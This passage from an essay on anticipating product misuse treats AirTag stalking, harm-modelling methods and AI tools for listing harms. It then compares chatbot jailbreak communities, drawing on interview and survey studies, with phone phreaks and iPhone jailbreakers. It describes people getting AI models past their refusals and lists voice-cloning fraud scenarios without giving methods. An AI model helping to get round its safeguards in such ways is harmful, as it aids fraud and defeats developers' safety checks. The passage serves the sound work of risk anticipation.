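Better information was available. In *Problem Statement*, a presentation for engineers working on a standard for such trackers, Olsen explains that abusers commonly tracked people's locations long before Bluetooth tags existed. Olsen works for the same charity, and she said in 2021 that staff taking in survivors had found trackers in bags and even in a child's stuffed animal. The charity had advised Apple on other matters but had no part in the AirTag, and iDrop News reported that Apple would not say whether it had consulted any domestic violence group. Apple's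 mistake seems to have been not asking people who knew about this kind of abuse, more than failing to imagine it.

Apple then improved the protections gradually. In June 2021 it cut the three days to a random period of 8 to 24 hours (MacRumors, *Apple Enhancing AirTags Anti-Stalking Measures With Android App and Shorter Sound Intervals*, 2021). It released an Android app that December, but The Guardian's *'I didn't want it anywhere near me'* noted that people had to know about the app, install it and keep it active. Apple's *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (2022) described misuse as rare, promised a warning during set-up that tracking people without consent is a crime in many places, and outlined plans for earlier alerts and louder tones. In May 2024 Google (2024) and Apple announced unwanted-tracking alerts that work across Android phones and iPhones. The second AirTag is 50 per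 cent louder than the first, and Apple (2026) still describes it as exclusively for tracking objects.

These changes helped but did not close the gap. *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking* (Gerhardt and Fassl, 2025) describes an experiment in which 50 people knowingly carried somebody else's AirTag. The warning appeared on all the iPhones but on only 14 of the 25 Android phones, even though every phone supported it and had the right settings. Because the sample was small, the true rate for such Android phones could plausibly be anywhere from about 37 to 73 per cent.

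In most cases the warning came after the person had arrived home. Apple delays it because people often borrow keys or travel in a car with a relative's belongings, and constant false alarms would teach them to ignore the warnings. But the delay can let a stalker find out where somebody lives. That matters far more to a woman on her way back from a first date than to one who shares a home with her stalker. The team has to describe both women to see that one delay can't suit them equally well.

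Engineers now do this more systematically. The *DULT Threat Model* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, describes typical victims as well as typical attackers. Delano, Lowell and Prabhu wrote the 2026 version, and one of them works for the domestic violence charity.

For the voice app, an entry such as "third parties" would be too vague to be useful. The team could instead name a colleague who speaks in a recorded meeting, an actor who earns a living by reading aloud, and a grandmother who answers a landline and recognises the voice. None of them has an account, so they can't use the delete button. An on-screen label would warn a newsletter subscriber that the voice is synthetic, but the grandmother wouldn't see it on a landline call.

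### Where the picture of the user comes from

Designers talk about users constantly, as the fibre-optic archives showed. Akrich (1998), in *Les utilisateurs, acteurs de l'innovation*, classifies where their ideas about users come from. They often draw on their own experience or that of people close to them. The voice app's designers copied their own voices, and one copied her husband's with his permission. They learned a lot about sound quality, but nothing about how it feels when someone you distrust has a copy of your voice.

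Designers also consult experts, especially when users can't speak for themselves. For example, makers of baby equipment ask nursery assistants and paediatricians. But an expert usually knows people in only one role. A speech therapist could tell the team a lot about patients who are losing their voices, but probably very little about bank fraud.

Earlier products are another source. Designers borrow features that people already know how to use and avoid those that people disliked. The voice app's team started from a program that read text in a few stock voices. Actors had recorded the voices under contract, so users never had to think about whose voice it was. The delete button made sense there too, because it removed only the user's own documents.

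Market surveys and tests bring in people from outside the design team. Surveys tend to reach likely customers, few of whom will tell a researcher that they would use a feature to impersonate their boss. Test results can contradict the designers' expectations. In a Nicaraguan project that Akrich studied, thirty women tried cooking with briquettes made from cotton stalks. The promoters had expected the price to be the main attraction, but the women found that the briquettes gave off no smoke, heated quickly and were easy to store. However, the people running a test usually set the tasks, as they did at Woolgar's firm. If they ask a woman to record her own voice, the test won't show whether she would try to use someone else's.

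Complaints reflect real use, but they come late and mostly from customers. Someone who discovers a copy of his voice may not know which company to write to.

Later researchers have found many more sources. Savolainen and Hyysalo, in *User Representations as a Design Resource*, cite a count of over thirty, in eight groups that include regulations and business models. Their own case study is somewhat encouraging for developers who work in secret. A manufacturer of industrial machinery forbade a design team to show its new battery-powered device to anyone outside the company. The team drew on earlier market studies, colleagues who had worked in customers' trades, and comparisons with backpacks and trumpet cases. The device got excellent reviews in its final tests.

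Several imperfect sources can evidently fill some of one another's gaps. But this manufacturer had known its customers' work for years, and the maker of an unfamiliar AI feature doesn't have that knowledge. The reviews also measured whether people liked the device, and someone who likes the voice app may still plan to misuse it.

### Comparing the script with real users

Before release, evidence about real users has to come from similar products and from people who know the setting. Akrich suggests getting those people to argue. She describes a meeting about a coal burner that had failed to catch on in France. The director of research blamed politicians for leaving too little time for basic research, and the head of the test station blamed installers for altering the design. Manufacturers said the researchers had ignored their customers, and the product manager blamed suppliers for inconsistent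 coal. Akrich would treat each accusation as a hypothesis and ask whoever made it for evidence. If nobody is arguing yet, the team can deliberately start a debate about an undecided question.

To test the assumption that the speaker is the account holder, the voice app's team could invite a newsletter writer, a speech therapist, a voice actor and a fraud investigator from a bank. The writer will probably agree with the assumption. The investigator may know how often callers already pretend to be customers, and the therapist may know how many patients rely on recordings that somebody else keeps. If nobody has evidence, the team should write "unknown" beside the assumption and decide how to check it after release.

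Even a well-chosen group will miss things. Savolainen and Hyysalo point out that users who help with a design are still guessing about their future needs and circumstances, which may change partly because of the product. The newsletter writer can describe how she works today, but she can't say with much confidence what she will want from a copy of her voice once she has had one for a year.

### How to recognise a poor script

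A reviewer can recognise a poor script without understanding speech technology. A script that names only customers shows that the team has not considered who else the feature affects. If it also names a non-user, the reviewer can ask what equipment that person has, how they know the user and how they would find out something was wrong. The AirTag's launch protections would have done badly on the first two questions.

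A script in which every assumption is enforced is also suspicious. Akrich argues that designers can build only part of a script into an object, because they always rely on users or surroundings for the rest. An appliance maker can design for several voltages or leave travellers to buy a converter, but in many countries it will take the electricity supply for granted. A team that claims its product enforces every assumption has probably worked out the assumptions from a list of its safeguards, or counted the terms of service as enforcement.

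The reviewer should also ask for the source of each statement about users. A statement such as "Users will copy their own voices" can sound like a finding even when there is no evidence for it. If the only source is the designers themselves, the reviewer at least knows that the team needs to talk to other people. Writing that nobody knows the source is embarrassing, but it is more useful than leaving an unsupported claim to look like fact.

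Some vagueness may be deliberate. Atkins (2026) reported in *Apple AirTag Plaintiffs Can't Get Class Cert. In Tracking Suit* that a judge refused in March 2026 to let stalking victims sue Apple as a group. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026) reports that people who say stalkers tracked them with AirTags then filed more than thirty separate lawsuits. They accuse Apple of knowing at launch that its safeguards were inadequate. An internal document stating that Android users would get no warning for three days would be very useful to their lawyers, so a company that fears such a case has a reason to keep its scripts short and vague.

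## Listing how users may depart from the expected use

A team can derive at least one departure from every assumption in a script. In the script for the voice-copying app, people copy their own voices, so the team can list "copies somebody else's voice". This method is quick, but it mostly produces the opposites of things the team already had in mind, so a longer list needs other prompts. The team also needs some idea of how much the list leaves out and which entries are worth its time.

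### Akrich's four forms

Akrich sorts what users do to a finished product into displacement, adaptation, extension and diversion. These differ in whether users change the product, its use or both.

Displacement means using an object for a different purpose without changing the object. When Akrich asked people what they did with their hair dryers, she heard about drying a healing wound, easing a stiff neck, hardening glue and fanning embers. None of these uses stops the dryer from drying hair. Most displacements stay within the home, but manufacturers occasionally seem to adopt one. Around 1992, nursery assistants at a Paris maternity hospital began giving babies vitamin D from a plastic syringe, because the cup that came with the bottle spilled easily and the vitamins stained clothes. Soon afterwards, the bottles came with a small plunger very like a syringe. Akrich thinks the assistants'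 use of syringes probably led to this change, though she didn't trace the connection.

Adaptation changes the object but keeps its main function. The designers of the solar lighting kit had pictured it in small rooms in houses and clinics. When villagers wanted to light the mosque, somebody had to lengthen the cables, but the kit still provided light from the sun.

Extension adds something to the object so that it does more. The French police had a computerised logbook for patrol reports and for statements from people who could not make a formal complaint. Its designer had left officers very little freedom in how they used it, partly to get better statistics. Some police chiefs therefore innovated outside the program, linking it to other programs and using the patrol records to build indicators of how unsafe people felt. They used these indicators to plan police work and to argue with the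 public, and shared them with colleagues at other stations.

Diversion gives the object a purpose unrelated to its script and ends its original use. From the 1930s, Caribbean musicians drummed on biscuit tins, dustbins and frying pans. Some cut oil drums in half and worked the top until it produced several different notes, after which the drums could no longer hold oil. Manufacturers now make steel drums from materials unrelated to oil. The barrel's designer can hardly have considered its sound, although, as Akrich points out, small children test nearly everything they pick up for noise.

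For the voice app, the four forms might suggest these uses:

| Form | What changes | A harmless use | A harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The use | A writer listens to a draft in her own voice to catch clumsy sentences | A man copies his former partner's voice and leaves her employer a message of resignation |
| Adaptation | The object | A user with poor sight installs a browser add-on that enlarges the app's buttons | Somebody automates new accounts to get past the ten-hour limit and sells audio editions of other people's newsletters |
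| Extension | The object, and its use as a result | A blind user connects the app to her calendar, which then reads out her appointments | A swindler connects it to a chatbot and a telephone line, so that a copied voice can hold a conversation |
| Diversion | The use entirely, and often the object | A musician feeds it birdsong and keeps the odd noises as percussion | Somebody plays a copied voice to a bank's voice-recognition system to get into an account |

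These categories fit software only loosely. Cutting up an oil drum ruins it for oil, but using the app for birdsong leaves it working as well as before. (The bank's customer may lose more, since the bank might stop accepting her voice.) A team could argue for some time over whether the bank fraud is a displacement, but the answer hardly matters once the fraud is on the list.

A more serious gap is that all four forms describe departures from the expected use. The list needs a separate heading for misuse that involves no departure, such as a man using the app to read his worthless investment newsletter to his subscribers.

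### Attackers, lead users and the public

Security engineers start from the attacker instead of the product. In 1999 the computer scientists John McDermott and Chris Fox proposed "abuse cases", modelled on the use cases that software designers write to describe how somebody gets a job done. An abuse case sets out the attacker's resources, skills and aims, and describes a complete interaction that harms the system or somebody with a stake in it. "Fraud" would therefore be too vague for the voice app. An abuse case might describe a man who has a free account, a minute of wedding video and no technical skill, and who wants the bridegroom's grandmother to send him money. Each detail gives the team something to question, such as whether somebody with a new free account needs to export audio on the first day.

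An abuse case can also get the details wrong. If Apple had written one for the AirTag about a stranger in a car park, it would have designed protections against strangers, which is roughly what it did. Abuse cases also tend to leave out people who mean well, such as a son who copies his late mother's voice to comfort his father but badly upsets him.

Another approach is to find "lead users", as Eric von Hippel, an American researcher on innovation, calls people who have a need months or years before most customers do and expect to gain a lot from a solution. In the 1970s, before he used the term, he studied scientific instruments and found that users had invented, built and first tried out about 80 per cent of the important improvements. Akrich complains that his early article doesn't explain what was special about scientific instruments. She tentatively suggests that users take over inventing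 in fields that demand a lot of skill and are changing quickly, or when a small group has needs that the market ignores.

Rock climbing in the 1980s was a field of the first sort. Climbers who wanted to train indoors screwed home-made wooden holds to boards. Then an amateur climber who was also an engineer made resin holds that felt much more like rock. He said that making them took both a sculptor and a climber. Dan Everard, an electronics engineer, met a neglected need when he designed a powered wheelchair for his daughter, who would never be able to walk. Children could use it from 12 months, while existing chairs were only suitable from three years.

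AI features change quickly and attract people whose needs other products don't meet, so they probably have many lead users. The voice app's team could look for radio dramatists and patients who are losing their speech. The app will also have harmful lead users. They are unlikely to accept an invitation to a workshop, so the team has to learn about them from people who investigate them.

Members of the public can also write scenarios. In *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger asked 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators to write about how generative AI might affect the news, and found that the groups expected partly different harms. To write a short story, people have to decide who gets hurt and how, which questionnaires rarely require. But stories also tend to be more convincing than the evidence warrants, a problem philosophers have debated.

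### What language-model tools add

A language model can generate a list of possible users, bystanders and harms in seconds, and several research groups have built tools that do this. There is fairly good evidence that these tools make the lists longer, but it is much less clear whether they make the lists better.

Farsight is a tool that appears beside the screen where someone is writing instructions for an AI application. It shows news reports of related incidents and generates an editable tree of possible uses, the people each use affects and the harms to them. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested the tool with 42 people who build applications by writing such instructions. Fourteen used Farsight, fourteen used a simpler version, and fourteen used a document that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling exercise with a published list of types of harm. Before and afterwards,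 everybody listed harms without help for two similar programs that summarise text. The second time, people who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.4 more harms and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more, while the number barely changed for those who had used the document.

On average, the raters did not find the items in these longer lists more likely or more severe. But they hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With ratings this noisy, Wang and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference in quality in either direction.

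The change in how participants thought may matter more than the count for anticipating repurposing. At the start, most looked for ways the software could fail. Afterwards, more of them began by asking who would use it and for what. One test application detected toxic language, and Farsight suggested that personnel departments might use it to screen job applicants. Participants usually hadn't expected this use, which is a good example of displacement. They told Wang and colleagues that imagining different uses was the hardest part of the exercise.

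*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) compares harms described by people with harms generated by a language model. Its tool pairs each entry in a list of people with each way an AI system might go wrong, and writes a short scenario for each pair, such as a good applicant whom a hiring system rejects. For five imaginary systems, 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, completed the scenarios. They produced 4,113 answers, and the researchers judged only 7 per cent of them to be meaningless or not a harm. For a system that monitors employees' messages, the crowd's answers covered an average of 13.7 kinds of harm for each affected group, GPT-3's covered 14.1, and the two sets combined covered 19.2. The other four systems showed the same pattern. Some of the gain may come from pooling twice as many answers, since a second crowd would presumably have added something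 as well.

According to a footnote in *AHA!*, some scenarios in pilot tests did not specify how anybody would use the system's predictions, and both the crowd workers and GPT-3 responded by describing bad uses. Buçinca and colleagues were looking for consequences, so they rewrote the scenarios to state the use. A team that wants to anticipate how users will repurpose a feature should leave the use open.

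Those participants worked alone, but development teams usually discuss such things together. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 participants, half of them with an AI assistant. The groups considered either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donated kidneys. The paper reports that groups with AI produced 48 per cent more ideas for the chatbot and 22 per cent more for the kidney system, although its own counts for the kidney system give 41 per cent. These totals include benefits and remedies as well as risks. Groups with AI listed 96 risks for the chatbot, compared with 80 in groups without it, and 46 for the kidney system, compared with 42. The kidney comparison had only two groups on each side, so a single talkative participant could account for the difference.

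Recruited experts rated the AI-assisted ideas about the chatbot as more plausible and more serious, but no more original. In the kidney case, there was little difference. Govers and colleagues also found that people tended to raise slow, society-wide risks, while the AI mostly suggested faults in the model. Groups preferred to start with their own ideas and use the AI when they got stuck. One participant said the group became less critical of the tool's suggestions when time was short. It seems sensible for the voice app's team to write its own list before asking a model for more, and to leave enough time to reject weak suggestions.

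Past incidents are another source of suggestions. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that searches 2,034 reported AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product. For an email marketing service, it found a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler search, which compared descriptions for similarity, returned a case in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous challenge. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the tool's choice more relevant in 212 of 246 comparisons, and in 128 of 150 comparisons for products from the following twenty months.

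That second result measures relevance, not foresight, because nobody checked whether the products went on to cause the harms. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores from which the tool learned, so its favorable ratings are not very surprising, although one of the researchers agreed with its ratings on 43 of 50 sampled comparisons. The 21 people who tried the tool rated their own risk plans higher afterwards on all eleven scales, but Tang and colleagues had no comparison group, and an extra hour of thought might have raised the ratings as much.

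In *ECHO* (2025), people and language models read scenarios about biased AI systems and choose the harms from multiple-choice answers. This makes the answers easy to compare, but nobody can choose a harm that isn't listed. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), a model writes stories and people name the harms themselves. The study measures how many categories of harm they cover and states that it doesn't assess whether the harms are correct or severe, which is reasonable for an early exercise. But neither this study nor those of Farsight, AHA!, RiskLens and the workshops compared a list with what later happened, so developers can't learn from them how much such a list would have predicted.

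### Estimating how many uses are missing

A team can at least estimate how incomplete its list is. Suppose that two teams work separately on the voice app. One lists 40 uses, the other lists 30, and 12 uses appear on both lists. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40 per cent. If it has also found 40 per cent of all the uses there are, then its own 40 uses are 40 per cent of the total, and the total is 100. The general formula multiplies the two lists and divides by the overlap:

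40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different uses between them, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

The calculation assumes that a use is no more likely to be on one team's list if it is on the other's. Teams with similar backgrounds violate this assumption because both easily think of the same uses. Their lists then overlap more than chance would predict, and because the calculation divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low.

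The error can be large. Suppose there are really 200 uses, 40 of them obvious to people like these and 160 obscure. The first team finds 24 of the obvious uses and 16 of the obscure ones. The second finds 18 and 12. If matches within each group occur by chance, the teams will on average share 24 × 18 / 40 = 10.8 obvious uses and 16 × 12 / 160 = 1.2 obscure ones. The total overlap is 12, as before, so the formula still gives 100, half the true number.

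Some uses may have no chance of appearing on either list. If both teams consist of young engineers who have never dealt with a violent partner or a confused parent, the estimate will leave out uses they can't imagine. It would be better to put the engineers in one team and the therapist, the voice actor and the fraud investigator in the other. But very different teams can make the estimate too high. If one team thinks only about fraud and the other only about disability, their lists may share just two uses, and the formula will give a total of 600.

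Small overlaps also make the estimate unstable. With 16 matches instead of 12 it would be 75, and with 8 it would be 150. Someone also has to decide what counts as a match, such as whether a prank voicemail is the same use as a forged resignation. For the system that monitored messages, the averages in *AHA!* imply that the crowd and GPT-3 shared about 8.6 kinds of harm for each group. The formula then gives a total of about 22, of which they had found 19. That looks nearly complete, but one of the kinds was "economic strain", which is broad enough for almost any list to include. GPT-3 had also learned from human writing, so it was hardly independent of the crowd.

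An estimate of 100 from two similar teams is therefore best read as "probably at least 100". It gives the developer reason to expect surprises, and perhaps to pay for a third team with different experience. The developer can't tell from it whether the missing 42 uses are mostly like the birdsong or the bank fraud, and the estimate leaves out uses that people will invent only after the app changes or other products appear alongside it.

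### Ranking the list

No team can give 58 entries equal attention. For any malicious use of an AI system, *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) suggests asking whether the system can do it at all (plausibility), how well it can do it (performance), and whether people actually do it (observed use).

A single success is enough to show that a use is plausible. With a colleague's permission, the team could copy her voice, play the copy over the phone and see whether it fools someone who knows her well. If the copy almost works, Goldstein and Sastry would allow a safety margin and may still count the use as plausible, because people often find ways to get more out of a system after its release.

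The performance question is whether anybody would bother to repurpose the feature, which depends on cost, reliability, ease of use and, above all, the alternatives. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, which attracted a lot of attention from policymakers. As Goldstein and Sastry point out, the exercise didn't test whether the chatbot was any better than an ordinary search engine, and later studies that made such comparisons had mixed results. For the voice app, the alternative is an impostor who rings a grandmother without a copied voice and blames a bad line for how he sounds. This already works on some people, so the team needs to know how many more would believe him if he used the app.

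Observed use covers what people do with the system, who they are and how often they do it. This evidence can correct bad guesses about motive. In the 1980s, American government analysts worried that if encryption source code became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. According to Goldstein and Sastry, the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. The analysts were right that encryption mattered, but wrong about who would misuse it and how.

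Before release, the app has no users to study, so the team has to look at similar products. Reports of past incidents help a little. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 of them and found that most involved harm to people who had not used the system, though it says the reports are probably not representative.

Judged on these three questions, the call to the grandmother belongs near the top of the voice app's list. The app can probably do it, a familiar voice is probably more persuasive than a bad line, and the fraud investigator may already have seen it done with other products. The attack on the bank's voice check is plausible but harder to place, because the team can't measure performance without a bank's cooperation. The team should mark that entry "untested" so that nobody later assumes it was tried and found impossible. The musician's birdsong can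 go at the bottom, even if it becomes popular, because it harms nobody.

The framework is mainly about likelihood, so a team also has to judge severity. Otherwise a common nuisance could rank above a rare disaster. The framework also doesn't identify uses missing from the list. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of a system that can imitate voices and has access to a radio. If nobody asks whether it could break into air traffic channels and cause a crash, nobody will test whether it would fool a pilot.

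### Nordmann's objection

Some philosophers object to speculating about how people might use a technology. Alfred Nordmann made the best-known case against it in *If and Then* (2007), which was about the ethics of nanotechnology. He criticized arguments that begin with "if", as in "if machines could one day read our thoughts", and continue with a "then" that calls for action. People who argue this way treat a mere possibility as something we must deal with now. Nordmann thought this was both bad logic and wasteful, because ethical attention is scarce and whatever goes to imaginary technologies is unavailable for real ones.

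This objection applies to the air traffic example. The system has to get onto the channel, the voice has to fool a pilot, and the pilot has to act on the false instruction before anybody corrects it. If the steps are independent and each has a one in ten chance of happening, the whole sequence has a one in a thousand chance. But a well-written page about the crash could easily make it seem more pressing than the call to the grandmother. Tools that produce many plausible stories make this worse. The professionals whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed warned that AHA! might replace the problem of thinking of harms with the demanding job of reviewing them.

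Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that people should focus on what matters most rather than what is most likely, because an unlikely event may matter a great deal if its consequences are bad enough. She added that a rule against speculation would leave new technologies without ethical guidance while they are developing. Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment, would keep the speculation but treat it as exploration, separate from ethical advice on decisions that are due now.

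Roache is right that a developer can't ignore a use just because it is improbable. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a plane crash would be a very good reason to act. But her reply depends on having a probability, and nobody has one for most entries on a list like this. Nordmann's warning is strongest in those cases, since a team that can't say how likely a use is will probably be guided by how vividly somebody described it.

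His objection applies much less to most of the voice app's list. He was writing about technologies that might never exist, whereas this app is nearly finished and the team can test many of the "ifs" in an afternoon. For the rest, writing the steps out separately takes very little effort. Under air traffic, the team would write that the app can't yet speak in real time and has no connection to a radio. If either of those changes, the team has a reason to move the entry up the list, and until then it can work on the grandmother's case.

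## Jailbreak communities compared with earlier hackers and hobbyists

When a team lists possible misuses, it is mostly guessing about people it has never met. But some of the people who try to get AI models past their limits work publicly and post their results, so developers can read their posts, talk to them and even hire them. AT&T dealt with a similar group in the 1960s and 1970s, when phone phreaks explored the American telephone network and made free calls. Apple did too from 2007, when iPhone owners began removing its restrictions from their phones. Enough time has passed to see how well the people who talked openly in those groups represented everyone else who used the same tricks.

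### Chatbot jailbreakers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon began posting screenshots of answers it should have refused to give. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023. They began with the people who posted most and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. A few worked on companies' red teams, but most tried to jailbreak models in their own time.

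Only two of the participants in the study by Inie and colleagues called what they did jailbreaking. Six called it "prompt engineering", and others preferred "alchemy" or "spellcasting". The researchers settled on "red teaming", although nobody had asked most of the participants to do it. They found that participants were looking for a model's limits, meant no harm, worked by hand and built on one another's results. Participants also accepted that they didn't really know why anything worked, which the researchers call an alchemist mindset.

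The main motives were curiosity and fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one participant. Some made a game of it, with goals such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead, and one challenged friends and family to play. Another wanted to show people that OpenAI's chief executive did not have his models under control. Some liked the attention on social media, and one admitted hoping for a job offer.

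Jailbreakers worked together informally. One participant thought the whole effort consisted of about a dozen people on Twitter, who adopted each other's ideas in group chats like improvising actors. Others shared their results on Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok. Most kept poor records, so a few bloggers who collected and explained examples became useful to everybody, including the companies. One professional red team began with an academic framework, then started over and collected methods much as Twitter users were doing.

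The finding that these people meant no harm is weaker than the others. Inie and colleagues treated open sharing as part of what makes the activity red teaming, and they recruited people who posted openly. Someone using a jailbreak to write threats had no reason to post about it or agree to a video call. The researchers acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. They also reached few women. Only four of the twelve people they approached who were not men agreed to an interview.

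*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), a later survey, screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024. About 36 per cent used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 of these regular users completed the survey properly. Between 25 and 28 per cent of these 906, depending on how missing answers are counted, had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. If the sample was typical, about one British adult in eleven had tried this, and hardly any of them can have belonged to a jailbreak community.

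The reasons people gave for trying to jailbreak a chatbot were split almost equally between entertainment, testing its limits and wanting a particular piece of information. One person was writing a book and needed a gory scene. Another said that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. The question covered any attempt, successful or not, so it probably included many people who had only reworded a request and tried again. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most cases better than "jailbreaking". Women made up 26 per cent of those who had tried, compared with 42 per cent of the regular users, so recruitment does not entirely explain the shortage of women in the interviews.

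The survey is better than the interviews at showing how common the behaviour is, but no better at detecting bad intentions. A novelist researching a poison and someone planning to use it could both have chosen "seeking specific information".

### Phone phreaks

AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network, and from the 1950s it let customers dial long-distance calls without an operator. It expected them to use the service to make paid calls. *Phreaking Politics in Modern America* (Bruggeman, 2026) describes how openly the company explained its new equipment. It advertised how the equipment worked in *Popular Mechanics*, made an educational film, and published something close to a set of instructions in its technical journal. Hobbyists used this information to build "blue boxes", handheld devices that let them call anywhere for free.

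Most phreaks were young white men, many of them students. One phreak later said that nearly half of the leading phreaks in 1968 were blind. Bruggeman writes that blind phreaks found respect in the group they did not get elsewhere. Students at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had got into the military's telephone lines said they cared more about fooling the system than about free calls. Susy Headley, one of the few women, remembered everybody trying to outdo everybody else.

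At first, phreaks learned from the phone company's publications and from each other. In October 1971 *Esquire* published Ron Rosenbaum's article about them, and by the middle of the decade the *Wall Street Journal* was suggesting that tens of thousands of Americans had tried phreaking. Rosenbaum told Nieman Storyboard that most phreaks had liked the publicity but some feared a crackdown. John Draper, the best known of them, told TechRadar that Rosenbaum should never have published the article.

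Also in 1971, the activist Abbie Hoffman and an engineering student started a newsletter that presented phreaking as a protest against AT&T, largely because of the company's part in the Vietnam War. The editors printed hundreds of diagrams and guides, and asked readers to contribute, copy the newsletter and pass it on. They also explained how to use stolen credit card codes and cheat on utility bills. When one reader proposed gluing shut the coin slots of public telephones, the editors objected that somebody might need to make an emergency call. A reader in Denver later reminded the others that the operators they were deceiving were poor too.

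The same newsletter thus served hobbyists, protesters and petty criminals, and the equipment had even more varied owners. Steve Wozniak and Steve Jobs, who later founded Apple, sold blue boxes to students in a dormitory. The RSA Conference review of *Exploding the Phone*, Phil Lapsley's history of phreaking, mentions Mafia bookmakers and members of the Hare Krishna movement among the people who made free calls. AT&T's director of corporate security said on television in 1978 that the culprits were doctors, lawyers and businessmen aged between 25 and 55.

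His description hardly matches the blind teenagers and students in the newspapers. Journalists met phreaks who enjoyed explaining what they did, and the company met people it had caught, so neither saw a fair sample of the users. A bookmaker did not want to appear in *Esquire*, and a student who made two careful calls late at night was less likely to be caught than someone who used a blue box for business every day.

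AT&T usually responded by prosecuting people and publicising the cases. Gum and Oxford's *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article for the Bell System's own magazine, reports 160 arrests and 144 convictions in 1976. Draper went to jail, and the company also publicised the cases of an actress and a millionaire financier. But if at least 10,000 people used such devices that year, the police arrested fewer than 2% of them.

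AT&T monitored the network to find them. Gum and Oxford stress that the first detection equipment was fully automatic and that the company took care to protect privacy, but they do not mention the scale of the monitoring. According to the website for *Exploding the Phone*, a project called Greenstar eventually tapped about 33 million calls.

Gum and Oxford report that the company lost about $27 million in a year to all kinds of long-distance fraud, but could prove that electronic devices caused only about $1 million of it. They admit the true figure might be many times higher, and Rosenbaum says an internal company memo put losses from phreaking at $50 million a year. If the provable figure is anywhere near right, then although the phreaks got more publicity, most of the losses came from people who used no blue box and instead gave false credit card numbers or charged calls to strangers.

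The same magazine interviewed a well-known phreak without naming him. He said phreaks had a code of making calls at night to avoid tying up lines, reporting faulty circuits, and never billing an innocent person. A company security official had testified that ordinary customers were billed, which the phreak denied. He had repeatedly offered to consult for AT&T, which always refused. He thought other phreaks would see such a job as a betrayal.

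Phreaking declined in the late 1970s and the newsletter closed in 1984. Bruggeman attributes this to better telephone equipment, prosecutions, fading interest and the appeal of home computers. AT&T could have foreseen the problem early. It found its first blue box in 1961, and even before that it might have considered that outsiders could be reading its technical journal.

### iPhone jailbreakers

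Apple expected iPhone owners to run only the software it supplied or approved. Programmers released the first tool for removing this restriction, known as jailbreaking, within days of the phone's launch in 2007. By February 2008 jailbreakers had Cydia, a catalogue of unapproved software, some months before Apple opened the App Store. In July 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, said that more than a million owners had reportedly jailbroken their phones, either to change networks or to install applications from elsewhere. Jailbreaking was easy to foresee, since people had been installing whatever they liked on personal computers for decades.

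A few skilled people did the difficult work, and everyone else used their tools. Nicholas Allegra, a 19-year-old student, wrote one that jailbroke an iPhone as soon as its owner visited a website. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) wrote in *Apple JailBreakMe Vulnerability* that the tool had been very difficult to create but was quite easy for others to modify. People with worse intentions could therefore benefit from Allegra's work. Apple released a fix, but it did not help people with older models or phones they had already jailbroken.

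iPhone jailbreaking also mixed hobby and crime. It let people change the look of their phones and install Chinese keyboards that they found easier to use than Apple's. It also let them install pirated applications, and in 2021 security researchers found malware in one of the places that distributed these. Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software, advised police forces to jailbreak suspects' iPhones so that they could install its tracking programs.

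Apple first opposed jailbreaking on legal grounds. When supporters asked the US authorities to exempt phone jailbreaking from a ban on breaking digital locks, Apple replied that an exemption would destroy the protection of its software and lead to copyright infringement. Apple lost, and the Library of Congress' *Breaking the Digital Locks* reports that the Librarian of Congress announced the exemptions on 26 July 2010. EFF pointed out that Apple could still obstruct jailbreaking through its software and contracts.

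A year later Apple hired Allegra as an intern. MacRumors' *Comex, the Hacker Behind JailbreakMe.com, Hired as Apple Intern* (2011) quotes his explanation that jailbreaking had been "really, really fun" but he was getting bored. Engadget's *JailbreakMe creator Comex joins Apple as an intern* (2011) assumed that someone who could find weaknesses in Apple's software would help make it safer. Facebook had reportedly just hired another well-known hacker, George Hotz, and Pereira (2011), in *iDevice hacker Comex to intern with Apple*, saw both appointments as part of one policy of hiring people a company cannot beat. Two hirings are weak evidence of a policy, but AT&T had turned down a similar offer.

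Apple also seems to have learned from what jailbreakers installed. The quick settings panel it introduced in 2013 and the dark mode it introduced in 2019 both resembled earlier add-ons for jailbroken phones. There are dozens of such pairs. They do not prove copying, because a darker screen is an obvious idea and lists of these pairs omit the add-ons that Apple never imitated. Still, a product manager in 2010 could have learned a lot from Cydia about what customers wanted.

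### How far the likeness goes

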